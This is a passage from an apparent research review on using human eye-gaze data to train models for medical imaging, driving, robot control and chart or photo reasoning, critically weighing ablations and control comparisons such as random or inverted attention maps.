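The more direct test is to remove gaze, and nothing else, from the full model. Liu and colleagues display a few attention maps from such a model, but their ablation (a comparison of versions with parts removed) gives no score for it. They do vary the number of gaze cases in the full model:

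| Gaze cases in pretraining | F1 score for reports |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.489 |
| 182 | 0.507 |
| 856 | 0.517 |
| All 1,711 | 0.525 |

The steady rise suggests that more gaze data helps. But the full model with 18 gaze cases did worse than the simpler version without gaze data or labels, which scored 0.507. Perhaps a very small amount of gaze data lowers the score, or perhaps scores vary by a point or two between training runs. Liu and colleagues ran their classification experiments three times and report the spread, but they give no spread for report writing.

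The formula for comparing gaze with the model's own map mattered about as much as using gaze at all. CoGaze uses a smooth gaze map and a measure related to the KL divergence. When Liu and colleagues replaced the smooth map with one that only marks patches as viewed or not viewed, the score fell to 0.509. With a measure of overlap between the gaze map and the model's map, it was 0.503. Both are close to the 0.507 of the simple version without gaze. Similarly, with EGD, gaze helped only after Watanabe's team changed the loss.

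The choice of measure had an even larger effect when the model had to recognise pneumonia without training on any labelled examples from the test collection. Its F1 score was 77.0% with the chosen measure, 69.8% with squared error and 59.2% with the overlap measure. Gaze from fewer than 1% of images can evidently change the model substantially, but without a score for the same model with no gaze, it is unclear whether the chosen measure helped the model or the other two hurt it.

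Liu and colleagues' most striking result is for tuberculosis, where CoGaze, again without labelled examples, reached an AUC of 0.947, 23.2 points above the best competing method. The whole system produced that gain, including its clinical context and other training tasks, and the ablations do not isolate how much gaze contributed.

### Models that learn from the scanpath

Other recent chest X-ray models learn from the order of a radiologist's fixations. Li and colleagues compared different orders and found that the real one worked best. If everything else stayed the same, this comparison isolates the value of the order. Measuring the value of knowing which patches the radiologist looked at would require a comparison with patches selected without gaze. GazeX learns to reproduce viewing paths, so the contributions of place and order likewise have to be separated from that of its underlying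 vision-language model.

### Where gaze helps most

A network trained with gaze can outperform the same network without gaze and still be worse than another model that doesn't use gaze. The table therefore compares the best gaze-trained network in each experiment with both its own gaze-free version and the best other model that did not use gaze. For CoGaze, it uses the version with gaze but without labels for findings, because that version has a direct gaze-free counterpart.

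| Experiment | Measure | Same network, no gaze | With gaze | Best other model without gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis, 400 training images (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy | 51.0% | 58.1% | 54.6% |
| Mammogram crops (Ma and colleagues) | Accuracy | 83.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Pneumothorax (Ma and colleagues) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.741 | 0.867 |
| Locating five findings (Hsieh and colleagues) | Average share found | 0.798 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
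| Writing reports (Liu and colleagues) | F1 | 0.507 | 0.522 | 0.505 |

In the three middle rows, choosing a different network improved results at least as much as adding gaze. For pneumothorax, the better model was a transformer with four times as many parameters, so gaze may still appeal to developers who need a small model. Consistent with the results for RegNet and DenseNet, gaze tends to help networks that perform poorly on a task and adds little to those that already perform well.

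Evidence is mixed on whether gaze helps most when labelled images are scarce. Researchers often expect it to, because gaze supplies locations that a model cannot learn from so few examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the average gain across the three networks was 2.9 points with 200 training images, 4.6 with 400, 4.1 with 600, 1.8 with 800 and 2.8 with 1,000. The gain was larger with 400 or 600 images than with 200, perhaps because a network with only 200 labelled images cannot make good use of the locations.

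CoGaze gives some further support. When Liu and colleagues adapted it to detect pneumothorax with 1% of the available labels, its F1 score was 76.6%. The next best model, EGMA, which was also trained on gaze, scored 73.8%, and the best of the others scored 68.6%. With all the labels, another model matched CoGaze's 97.4%. For pneumonia, its lead over the next best model shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3. But on a collection with labels for 14 conditions, its lead was only 0.6 points with 1% of the labels and 0.8 with all of them. These comparisons are between whole systems, so gaze may not be the reason for the differences.

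There is little sign that gaze helps especially with rare findings. The F1 score of 0.522 pools all the findings, so common ones dominate it. Liu and colleagues also calculated an average that gives each of the 14 findings equal weight. Adding gaze raised this average by 1.1 points and the pooled score by 1.5 points. If gaze were especially good for rare findings, the equal-weight average should have risen more than the pooled score. CoGaze was trained on only 1,711 gaze cases, which may have included very few examples of the rarest findings.

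The case for gaze is stronger when the aim is to teach a model where an abnormality is. A gaze map shows location, which an ordinary diagnostic label does not, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' model located findings more accurately after learning from gaze maps. Two brain MRI studies by Stember and colleagues used gaze in place of hand-made labels. In the first, a radiologist's gaze and dictation together supplied the positions of lesions, and Moradizeyveh and colleagues report an accuracy of 92% for this study. In the second, a radiologist moved his eyes around the tumours, and networks trained on the resulting outlines did about as well as networks trained on hand-drawn ones.

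The second result does not apply directly to gaze recorded during normal reading, because the radiologist was deliberately pointing with his eyes. In normal reading, radiologists also look at harmless structures, so the location labels are rougher. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' model learned more from hand-drawn ellipses than from gaze. Recording gaze therefore makes more sense for a hospital that can't pay radiologists to mark every abnormality, since it may get useful location labels from work they already do.

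## Training results in driving and robot control

A driving model's output affects the next image it receives, unlike a diagnostic model's answer, which has no effect on the next X-ray. A late turn puts the car somewhere the drivers in the training data never were. Errors can build up this way, so a model that accurately predicts a driver's actions on recorded video may still drive badly.

Researchers test these models in three settings. On recorded video, they compare the model's outputs with what the driver did, and a mistake has no consequences. In a simulator, the model controls a virtual car or robot, so one mistake can lead to another. Tests on a real robot add camera noise, changing light and objects that slip. All the driving results below come from recordings or simulators, but some of the robot results come from real robots.

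### Causal confusion

Most of these models learn by imitation. Given a camera image, the model learns to predict the action a person took. This can lead to a kind of shortcut called causal confusion, in which the model responds to something that accompanies the person's action but didn't cause it.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) adapts a well-known example in which the camera inside a car can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, this light predicts braking at least as well as the traffic light ahead, which may be small or partly hidden. A model that relies on the dashboard light will do very well on the recordings. But when the model drives, the light stays off until the brake is on, so the car may never start to brake.

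Gaze might point the model to the real cause, because a driver approaching a junction looks at the traffic light and not at the dashboard light. Banayeeanzade and colleagues write this as an assumption:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

Here g is the driver's gaze, s stands for the causes of the correct action, and t stands for everything else that may accompany that action. "Do" means that someone sets s and t to chosen values instead of observing them. The assumption is that switching only the dashboard light on or off would not change where the driver looks. The team proves from this assumption that a model is unaffected by such cues if its image features can be computed from the gaze map alone. These features can't contain information about the dashboard light because the gaze map contains none.

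No useful driving model can meet that condition. A gaze map can show that the driver looked at the traffic light, but not whether it was red. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs more information from the image than gaze can supply, and once it takes in more, the guarantee no longer holds. They also accept that irrelevant things sometimes distract experts. How much gaze helps against causal confusion therefore has to be tested by experiment.

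### GABRIL

GABRIL is a heatmap penalty. Its gaze map for frame i combines gaze points from the frames before and after it:

ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I), for j from −k to k

N is a Gaussian centred on a gaze point, and γ sets its width. Both α and β are below one, so gaze points from more distant frames count for less and spread more widely. For video games, α is 0.7, which gives a gaze point three frames away a weight of 0.7³, or about 0.34. The map includes gaze points from both earlier and later frames, because people's next few looks tend to land on objects that are about to matter. Values in the finished map range from zero to one.

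The team computes the model's map by taking the absolute values of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, averaging them, applying a softmax and enlarging the result to the size of the image. Training then minimises the error in the predicted actions plus λ times the mean squared difference between the two maps. The model's map shows where its features are strong, but unlike Grad-CAM it isn't tied to a particular output, so strong features at a traffic light may not be the ones that determine whether the car brakes.

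The main experiments used 15 Atari games, for which the team recorded 1,160 minutes of human play with eye tracking. In a second version of every game, they added a marker of the player's previous action to the training images to create causal confusion. Players often repeat an action for several frames, so a model can predict the next action fairly well by copying the marker. For each game and method, the team trained eight models and ran each one 100 times.

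Without the marker, GABRIL scored on average 13.0% higher than plain imitation, and with it, 27.1% higher. OREO, a method that hides whole objects at random during training and needs no gaze, also gained 13.0% without the marker, but only 11.3% with it. Gaze thus had its clearest advantage when the images contained a misleading cue, as expected if it draws the model away from such cues. Combining GABRIL with an older gaze method, GMD, gave the best results in both versions, with gains of 22.7% without the marker and 32.7% with it.

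However, using gaze prevented only about a quarter of the drop in score caused by the marker. Averaged over the 15 games, plain imitation scored 30% lower with the marker, and GABRIL scored 22% lower. In the game Demon Attack, GABRIL beat plain imitation in both versions, but its score fell from 1,123 to 437 when the marker was present. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that GABRIL isn't designed for confusion over time, in which a model works out the previous action from a series of frames and repeats it.

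For driving, the team used CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. They chose ten tasks that seemed likely to cause confusion and recorded 20 human drives of each, 71 minutes in total. GABRIL improved the driving score, which reflects collisions and how much of the route the car completes, by 8.2% on familiar routes. On routes with new combinations of weather and lighting, it improved the score by 8.5%. (The paper's abstract gives much larger figures, 179% for Atari and 76% for CARLA, but these compare GABRIL's gain with the next best method's gain.)

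The CARLA result is weaker evidence than the Atari one. The team trained only one model per method, so differences between training runs could explain part of the gain. They also didn't add a misleading cue, so the test can show that gaze helped the model drive, but not that it helped by reducing causal confusion.

### Driving models from 2019

Xia, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention*, built a driving model that imitates the human eye's combination of blurry peripheral vision and sharp central vision. Its input is the whole dashboard-camera frame, reduced from 720 by 1,280 pixels to 72 by 128, plus two sharp patches cut from the original frame. A separate network, trained on the BDD-A gaze maps, predicts where people would look, and the patches are cut from those places. The model then predicts the car's speed one second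 later.

The team trained the model on 5,588 recorded videos, most of them 40 seconds long, and compared several ways of placing the patches on held-out videos:

| Position of the sharp patches | Mean error in speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| No patches | 9.6 |
| Random | 11.2 |
| Centre of the frame | 9.4 |
| Two highest points of the predicted gaze map | 9.1 |
| Random, in proportion to predicted gaze | 8.5 |

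Random patches did worse than none, so extra detail alone does not help. Xia and colleagues suggest that badly placed patches add distracting information. Central patches were a strong baseline, because the centre usually shows the road the car is about to enter and drivers look there most of the time. Placing the patches at the two highest points of the gaze map reduced the error by only 0.3 km/h more than central patches did.

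The last row shows a larger gain, but some of it may come from varying the patch positions. The two highest points of a gaze map often lie side by side and stay there, so 92% of the patch area overlapped from one frame to the next. When the team drew the positions at random in proportion to predicted gaze, the overlap fell to 32% and the model saw more of the scene in detail. A fair comparison would have needed patches whose positions varied in the same way around the centre.

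Gaze-guided patches helped more when the driver had to react to people. Xia and colleagues selected video segments where a written explanation of the driver's action mentioned a pedestrian or person. At speeds below 36 km/h, the improvement over the model without patches was significantly larger in these segments than in others (p = 0.002). This is plausible because a pedestrian can be almost invisible at 72 by 128 pixels. But the team did not repeat this analysis with central patches, which might have revealed many of the same pedestrians. The study also used only recorded video, so wrong predictions had no effect on the car's speed.

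Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019), in *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, gave a driving model predicted gaze as input. They recorded 2.7 hours of gaze from people driving in a virtual-reality version of CARLA and trained a network to predict it. They used its predictions to darken the parts of each image where a driver would be unlikely to look. The best of their five driving models processed the original and darkened images in separate branches. Its error in predicting steering, throttle, brake and speed was 25.5% lower than that of a standard model trained on the original images.

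That figure measures how closely the model reproduced an expert's control inputs, not how safely it drove. The expert was a computer program that used the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian instead of vision, whereas the gaze data came from people. The team included a good comparison, a mask made from the average of all the gaze maps, but used it only in a model with one branch, so part of the improvement may come from the second branch itself.

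### FocusDrive

Predicting a driver's gaze and planning a safe path are different skills, and *FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) shows why they need separate scores. It trains one version of a vision-language model to predict gaze and another to plan the car's path. Both versions can refer to a particular patch of the image mid-sentence.

The gaze version was trained on eye-tracking datasets including DR(eye)VE, LBW and BDD-A, so it shares their limitations. On 21,985 test frames, its maps correlated with human gaze maps at 0.639 in normal driving, 0.670 in safety-critical scenes and 0.515 in accidents, compared with 0.613, 0.618 and 0.471 for the strongest earlier model. These scores measure only how well the model predicts where people look.

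The planning version receives one front-camera image, a navigation command, and the car's speed and acceleration. When an object needs attention, the model first names it and refers to its image patch. It then writes a short plan, such as slowing down, and gives eight positions for the car over the next four seconds. Liu and colleagues tested it on 12,146 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. A program scores each planned path out of 100, based on collisions, rule-breaking, comfort and progress. The test is more demanding than comparing controls on video, but less demanding than driving in CARLA because other road users keep to their recorded movements whatever the model does.

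FocusDrive scored 91.1, and the best rival planner scored 90.6. A more informative comparison is with the team's own model that reasons in words without pointing to a patch. After imitation training, pointing raised the score from 87.6 to 88.9. After further training that rewarded high-scoring paths, pointing raised it from 90.2 to 91.1.

This gain comes from manual annotation, not eye tracking. A single annotator marked the object that mattered in 13.1% of the scenes used to train the planning version. These marks are conscious judgements about what a driver should consider, whereas a gaze record also includes glances that had no effect on the driving. When the team supplied the marked positions as written coordinates instead of patch references, the score after imitation training was 88.2, so roughly half of the 1.3-point gain came from naming a position in any form.

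The choice of marks may also have made the model cautious. In 89% of the marked scenes, the correct plan involved slowing down. The finished model had the best collision score of all the planners compared, but it made less progress than several of them. Liu and colleagues did not test whether redirecting the model's reference to a different object changed the plan, so it is unclear how much the plan depends on the referenced object.

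### Robot arms

The robot experiments use vision-language-action models, the kind of robot controller that Pani and Yang trained with a penalty based on predicted gaze. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, use the same penalty with gaze recorded from people operating the robot. Zhou and colleagues, who draw crosshairs instead, also tested the penalty on their own recordings. The average success rates on real robots were:

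| Method | Real-robot test | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, predicted gaze (Pani and Yang) | 3 tasks | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Penalty, recorded gaze (Pani and colleagues) | 18 tasks, 100 runs each | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Penalty, recorded gaze (Zhou and colleagues) | 6 tasks, 50 runs each | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Crosshair (Zhou and colleagues) | 6 tasks, 50 runs each | 26.3% | 56.0% |

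Most of Pani and Yang's evidence comes from a simulator, where the penalty raised average success over four groups of tasks from 82.0% to 90.8%. In one of these groups, the robot has to pick up a bowl identified by its position. More than half of that group's improvement came from one of its ten arrangements, a bowl next to the plate, for which success rose from 50% to 100%. The penalty lowered success in two other arrangements.

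Pani and Yang also measured how closely attention followed gaze. The share of the gaze map that fell within the model's ten most attended patches rose from 19% to 51%. The model was trained on the same kind of predicted gaze maps, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The measurement is still useful because the penalty was very weak (λ = 0.001) and might not have moved attention at all. The large shift makes the change in attention a plausible cause of the extra successes, though only an intervention test could confirm it.

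In another experiment, Pani and Yang blurred the training images away from the predicted gaze point. Success on the bowl tasks fell to 78.5%, compared with 85.9% for the model trained without gaze. They suggest that the robot needs to see the surroundings, such as the shape of the table, to place its hand precisely. Xia and colleagues' driving model avoids this loss because it keeps a view of the whole scene.

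### GazeAct and its control conditions

For *GazeAct*, twenty people controlled a robot remotely while watching its camera feed on a screen with a built-in eye tracker. They produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The operator saw one camera view at a time, but the model uses several, so software estimated where each gaze point would lie in the other views. In a check of 300 frames, these estimates were off by 1.36 patches on average. When the software could not make a reliable estimate, it substituted a map centred on the middle of the image. This happened for 20 to 30% of points in the wrist cameras' views.

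In the real-robot test, success rates rose on all 18 tasks, by 3 to 25 percentage points. The average gain was 10.5 points, which luck in individual runs can't explain, given 1,800 runs per method.

Pani and colleagues then replaced the recorded gaze with other maps on six of the tasks:

| Map used in the penalty | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
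| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

The even and central maps both made the robot worse, so an arbitrary penalty doesn't help. Predicted gaze gave a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 14 for recorded gaze, so more than half of the benefit was available without an eye tracker. A map that marked the object named in the instruction might have worked as well as gaze, but none of the controls tested this.

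In half of the 1,800 runs, the team moved objects, changed the appearance of things nearby or added unfamiliar objects. If gaze worked mainly by stopping the model from relying on incidental features, it should have helped more in these runs. The gain was 10.0 points, compared with 11.0 in the standard runs. In Pani and Yang's simulator, however, the advantage on the bowl tasks grew slightly when the lighting changed, from 9.6 to 11.9 points. Neither result suggests that reducing reliance on incidental features was the main benefit.

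### What the crosshair added

Zhou and colleagues recorded 200 demonstrations of each of their six tasks. The gaze crosshair raised success most when the robot put a toilet roll on a spindle, from 18% to 72%, and hardly at all when it folded a towel, from 42% to 44%. When one model learned all six tasks, its success rate over 120 runs was 49.2% with the crosshair, compared with 20.8% without gaze.

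The penalty did much less well in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where it lowered success from 42% to 20% on the towel task and from 16% to 8% on clearing a table. They used Pani and Yang's λ instead of tuning it for their own robot, so the penalty may not have performed at its best. They also trained each model only once, and some of these figures might change with a second training run.

When the crosshair was removed at deployment, success on stacking bowls, the only task tested, fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% achieved with the penalty. With 50 runs in each condition, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

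In a stronger experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied what the crosshair marked and trained a separate model for each kind of mark. The robot had to catch a rolling table-tennis ball and put it in a bin. Without a crosshair, it succeeded in 14% of 50 runs. A crosshair in a random place gave 10%, and one on the ball gave 12%. Success rose to 38% when a simple program calculated where the ball would be about half a second later and put the crosshair there. Placing the crosshair where a human was predicted to look gave 52%, which is not clearly better than 38% over so few runs.

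So the crosshair helped by showing where the ball was going. In the recordings, almost a second before their arms began to move, operators settled their eyes near the place where they would meet the ball. The ball arrived about half a second after their arms started moving. For that second and a half, the gaze map marked empty table. The operators judged where to reach from the motion of the ball, which was elsewhere in the image.

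## Training results on photographs, charts and visual search

Almost anybody can read a bar chart or find a person in a crowd, so researchers can record volunteers doing these tasks instead of radiologists. Gaze from non-experts can still show a model which parts of an image contain the evidence for an answer. How much this helps may depend on what the viewers were trying to do during recording.

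### Gaze as a guide to reasoning

Sarch and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, using a method that turns fixations into written reasoning. They recorded 58 people over 7,109 trials: 2,312 questions about charts, 2,652 counting tasks and 2,145 searches. Participants used a chin rest in front of a 1,000 Hz eye tracker and explained their reasoning aloud. They could zoom in on the spot they were looking at, or mark it to keep track of what they had already counted or searched.

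The small model that learned to imitate these chains of reasoning was Qwen3-VL-8B. In most conditions a much larger model wrote the chains, and the team varied how it had to use the fixations. Most of the resulting models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own chains and training rewards those that reach the right answer. This second stage used no gaze. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks (standard test sets), two for each kind of task:

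| Source of the chains | Accuracy after imitation | Gaze score after imitation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| Larger model, no gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Fixations and the participant's own words | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Larger model, a step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
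| The same, with fixations from another trial | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Larger model, selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Larger model, fixations as optional hints | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

The gaze score measures how well a smooth map, made from the points the model names in its reasoning, predicts a person's fixations. A map that scores zero predicts them no better than a uniform map, and each extra bit doubles the typical probability assigned to the fixated places. Half of a person's own fixations predict the other half with a score of 1.97 bits.

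This score covers only the places the model mentions. Sarch and colleagues caution that it doesn't capture the order or duration of fixations, or the model's internal attention. They partly address order and duration with extra analyses, in which the model trained with hints also matched the sequence of human looks better than the model trained without gaze. For internal attention, they show only a few example images.

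Using fixations as hints raised accuracy by 1.1 points compared with training on reasoning chains written without gaze. Most of the improvement over the original model, 8.7 of 9.8 points, came from imitating the larger model's reasoning. The team averaged results over three test runs rather than three training runs, so chance differences in training could explain part of the 1.1 points.

The gain came mainly from visual search in high-resolution pictures, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on counting and fell by 0.5 points on chart questions. This makes sense if gaze is most useful when the evidence is small and hard to find. After reinforcement learning, the advantage in search shrank to 0.6 points, and the overall advantage disappeared.

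A separate test supports the value of the hints. When the team gave the larger model hints from other trials, accuracy after imitation fell from 65.3% to 63.4%, slightly below the result without gaze. The gaze score fell only to 0.68, probably because the larger model's instructions were to rely on the image when the fixations didn't fit.

Gaze agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy across these conditions. Requiring a step for every fixation gave the highest gaze agreement after imitation, but the model was barely more accurate than before training. Replacing the fixations with those from other trials then removed almost all the gaze agreement without changing the accuracy.

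Training with gaze hints improved the model's visible reasoning but not the accuracy of its answers. Sarch and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, check one randomly chosen point and the claim attached to it in each of 1,500 outputs per model. After reinforcement learning, the claim was correct and the point was on or near its target in 74.9% of outputs from the model trained with hints, compared with 70.5% without gaze. Two people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with these combined judgements 84% and 86% of the time. The improvement would benefit a user checking the model's reasoning.

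### ChartGaze

For *ChartGaze*, 32 students answered yes/no questions about charts, such as whether imports had risen over time. The team collected 4,638 gaze maps and used 3,716 of them for training. The model's own map averaged the attention weights between the text and the image in the early layers.

The penalty multiplies the squared difference between the maps at each point by 1/(1.1 − G), where G is the gaze value on a scale from zero to one. The weight is about 0.9 where nobody looked and 10 at the brightest point, so an error there counts 11 times as much. The team trained each model three times with the penalty and three times without it:

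| Model | Accuracy without gaze | Accuracy with gaze | Correlation with gaze maps, before | Correlation with gaze maps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.6% | 63.8% | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.9% | 65.5% | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.4% | 67.9% | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.5% | 72.7% | 0.09 | 0.44 |

"Before" refers to models trained without the penalty, and "after" to models trained with it. Gaze agreement rose by a similar amount in all four models, but ChartGemma's accuracy hardly changed. ChartGemma had already trained on 122,857 charts, and the team suggests that it had learned a way of attending to charts that worked well without resembling human gaze. InternVL2-8B gained more with less training data, improving by 3.9 points with a quarter of the data and 2.6 with all of it.

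These gains depended on the width of the smoothing, the loss function and the layers it was applied to. Doubling the smoothing width raised TinyLLaVA's correlation with the gaze maps from 0.39 to 0.49, but reduced its accuracy to 61.5%, lower than when it was trained without gaze. As with the LBW driving data, the broader maps were easier to match but less useful for finding the answer. Of the four loss functions the team tried, only the weighted squared difference beat training without gaze. Applying this loss to all the layers instead of the first ten reduced accuracy to 57.3%.

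The dataset has only training and validation sets, so the team probably chose these settings using the same questions on which it reports the gains. If so, the gains may be smaller on new charts.

In another test on InternVL2-8B, the team masked the areas that people had viewed. Accuracy fell to 59.9% for the gaze-trained model and 60.1% for the model trained without gaze. The advantage of gaze training disappeared, which is good evidence that the advantage came from information in those areas.

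It is less clear whether gaze training made the model rely less on the parts of the chart that people did not look at. Masking those parts lowered the gaze-trained model's score by 4.2 points and the other model's by 2.5. When the team blurred them instead, the drops were nearly equal, at 1.1 and 1.3 points.

Training on the new dataset also made the models worse at answering open-ended questions. On ChartQA, an established benchmark, InternVL2-8B scored 83.3% before this training and, afterwards, 50.3% without gaze and 53.1% with it. Training on full-sentence answers made the drop smaller, with scores of 77.3% without gaze and 79.9% with it. In both cases the score was nearly three points higher with gaze, but still below the original model's.

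### Comparing two categories

Earlier work used gaze to help classifiers distinguish similar categories. *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (Rong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CUB-GHA, a set of gaze maps for 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The 25 participants had no special knowledge of birds. In each trial, they compared photographs of two similar species, such as the barn swallow and the tree swallow, for as long as they liked. They then saw another photograph for three seconds and had to say which of the two species it showed.

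The task was designed to draw people's eyes to the distinguishing feature. In 84.4% of the photographs, people looked longest at the part of the bird that differed most between the two species.

Rong and colleagues cropped nine heavily viewed regions from each training photograph and added them to the training set. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 85.6% to 88.0% without needing gaze data at test time. Regions chosen with Grad-CAM gave 87.7%, so most of the gain did not require an eye tracker.

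Gaze had a clearer advantage when the classifier received a gaze-weighted copy of each image during both training and testing. Accuracy was 87.0% with gaze maps and 85.0% with Grad-CAM maps. But the viewers had just seen an example of the correct species, so their gaze may have contained hints that a classifier without gaze data would lack.

*Gaze-Guided Learning* (Li, Xue and Su, 2025) used a similar procedure with everyday categories. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets viewed all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. They first looked freely at two images from different categories, then spent five seconds looking at another image from one of those categories. As Li and colleagues describe it, the procedure did not require participants to name the category.

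Accuracy rose for all five networks tested when the classifier received the gaze path as an extra input. ResNet-50, the least accurate without gaze, improved the most, from 71.0% to 81.8%, while MambaOut, the most accurate without gaze, improved the least, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Li and colleagues argue that gaze corrected shortcuts. In one example, a classifier had learned to associate people with horses because the training images of horses often showed riders. As evidence, they present images that the ordinary classifier got wrong because it attended to misleading features, and that the gaze-assisted classifier got right.

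The accuracy gains can't establish this, because the test images are a random sixth of the same collection, so horses should appear with riders about as often as they do in training. A better test would compare images of horses without riders and people without horses. The classifier also needs a person's gaze path for every test image, and that path may reveal something about the object's shape.

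### Watching one's own actions

*Gaze-VLM* used recordings of people who wore cameras and eye trackers during everyday activities, rather than people looking at pictures. Models learned to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds. The gaze penalty applied only during training.

The team scored each description by how close its meaning was to a reference written by GPT-4V, with 100 as a perfect match. Across five models, gaze raised the score by 8.9 to 10.5 points for predictions and by 4.9 to 6.9 points for descriptions of current activity. The gains were somewhat smaller on a second video collection that the models had not trained on. Gaze may have helped more with prediction because people often look at an object before reaching for it. These gains in similarity scores can't be compared directly with percentage-point gains in accuracy.

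### Does a closer match between tasks help more?

*DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) also measures how much a viewer's task changes their gaze. It compares two otherwise identical models trained to predict fixations, one on people searching for a named object and the other on people viewing pictures freely. On photographs that people had searched, the search model scored 3.27 bits per fixation and the free-viewing model 2.15, which means the search model typically gave the fixated places more than twice the probability. Almost all of the difference came from photographs that contained the target.

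One might therefore expect gaze to help a model most when the viewers were doing the same task as the model. The training results don't clearly follow that pattern:

| Study | What the viewers did | What the model had to do | Gain from gaze | Gaze at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarch and colleagues | Answered a question, counted or searched | The same kinds of task | 1.1 points after imitation, none after reinforcement learning | No |
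| *ChartGaze* | Answered a yes/no question | The same kind of question | 0.2 to 2.6 points | No |
| Rong and colleagues | Chose between two similar species | Choose among 200 species | 2.4 points with added image regions | No |
| Li and colleagues | Looked at an image after seeing two categories | Choose among ten categories | 0.7 to 10.8 points | Yes |

The closest matches produced some of the smallest gains. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) trained a model to answer questions about photographs using an attention map for each question, and accuracy rose by only 0.11 to 0.15 points. However, a program generated those maps to imitate human attention, so recorded gaze might have helped more.

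Li and colleagues got large gains with a looser match between the viewers' task and the model's, but their classifier had the advantage of receiving gaze at test time. The studies also use different networks and baselines, and either difference could easily hide an effect of the viewers' task.

Comparisons within a study are slightly more informative. In Sarch and colleagues' experiments, the viewers' task matched the model's equally well for charts, counting and search, but only search improved by more than a point. A close match between the tasks is evidently not enough to produce a gain that large.

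Rong and colleagues also tried both of their methods on EGD, the collection of chest X-rays read by one radiologist. On birds, adding heavily viewed regions to the training set helped more than weighting images by gaze (2.4 points against 1.4), but on X-rays it helped less (0.9 against 3.5). They attribute this to the different tasks viewers did while their gaze was recorded. The bird viewers concentrated on a distinguishing feature, whereas the radiologist's fixations were spread over many places that might matter. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the images, viewers and networks also differed.

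There is too little evidence to tell whether gaze data helps a model more when the people recorded were doing a task closer to the model's own. None of these studies trained the same model on the same images with gaze from two different tasks. Zhang's photographs could be used for this comparison, since they come with gaze from both people searching them and people memorising them.

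## Checking that gaze caused the improvement

Adding gaze to training has side effects that could each raise accuracy on their own. A heatmap penalty makes the training answers harder to fit, a mask hides most of each image, and recordings from several readers multiply the number of training images. To show that gaze caused the improvement, researchers have to compare the model with one trained the same way on maps that contain no information about where people looked in each image.

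### Equal gains from random maps

*Taking a HINT* (2019) presents HINT, a method for training models that answer questions about photographs. HINT ranks the regions of a photograph by how strongly each affects the model's score for the correct answer, and penalises the model when this ranking differs from the one in a human attention map. The paper argues that HINT helps models perform better on test data that differs from the training data because it teaches them to use the relevant part of the photograph.

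The changed data came from VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the training and test questions have different mixes of answers. For example, "white" might be the most common answer to colour questions in training but rare in the test. A model that guesses the most common training answer without using the picture will then do badly on the test.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with meaningless maps. They inverted the human maps, so that training favoured the regions people had considered unimportant, and they also tried random numbers. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

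| Maps used in training | Training questions | Test with a changed mix of answers | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Inverted human | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random, new on every pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |

Every kind of map raised accuracy on the changed test by about eight points, and the small differences between them were not significant. All of them lowered accuracy on the training questions. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked by making the usual answers harder to memorise. They got the same benefit without any maps, with 48.9% accuracy on the changed test, by teaching the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the training set.

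The human maps did affect which regions the model was sensitive to. For 29.8% of its correct answers, the most influential region was among the three that people had rated most relevant, a higher share than when it was trained with the meaningless maps. Training had therefore improved both accuracy and agreement with people, but the agreement did not cause the gain in accuracy. A gaze penalty could raise accuracy in the same way, although these maps did not come from an eye tracker.

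### Comparisons that isolate gaze

Researchers can use several comparisons to test whether gaze caused a gain. The last column of the table gives the explanation they can reject if the model with real gaze still does better or keeps its gain.

| Comparison | What it keeps the same | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze from a different image | Size, shape and number of gaze maps | Any map with human-looking patterns would help |
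| Random masks of equal area | Amount of each image hidden | Hiding part of the image helps by itself |
| A central mask | Emphasis on one area of the image | The model only needed to favour the middle |
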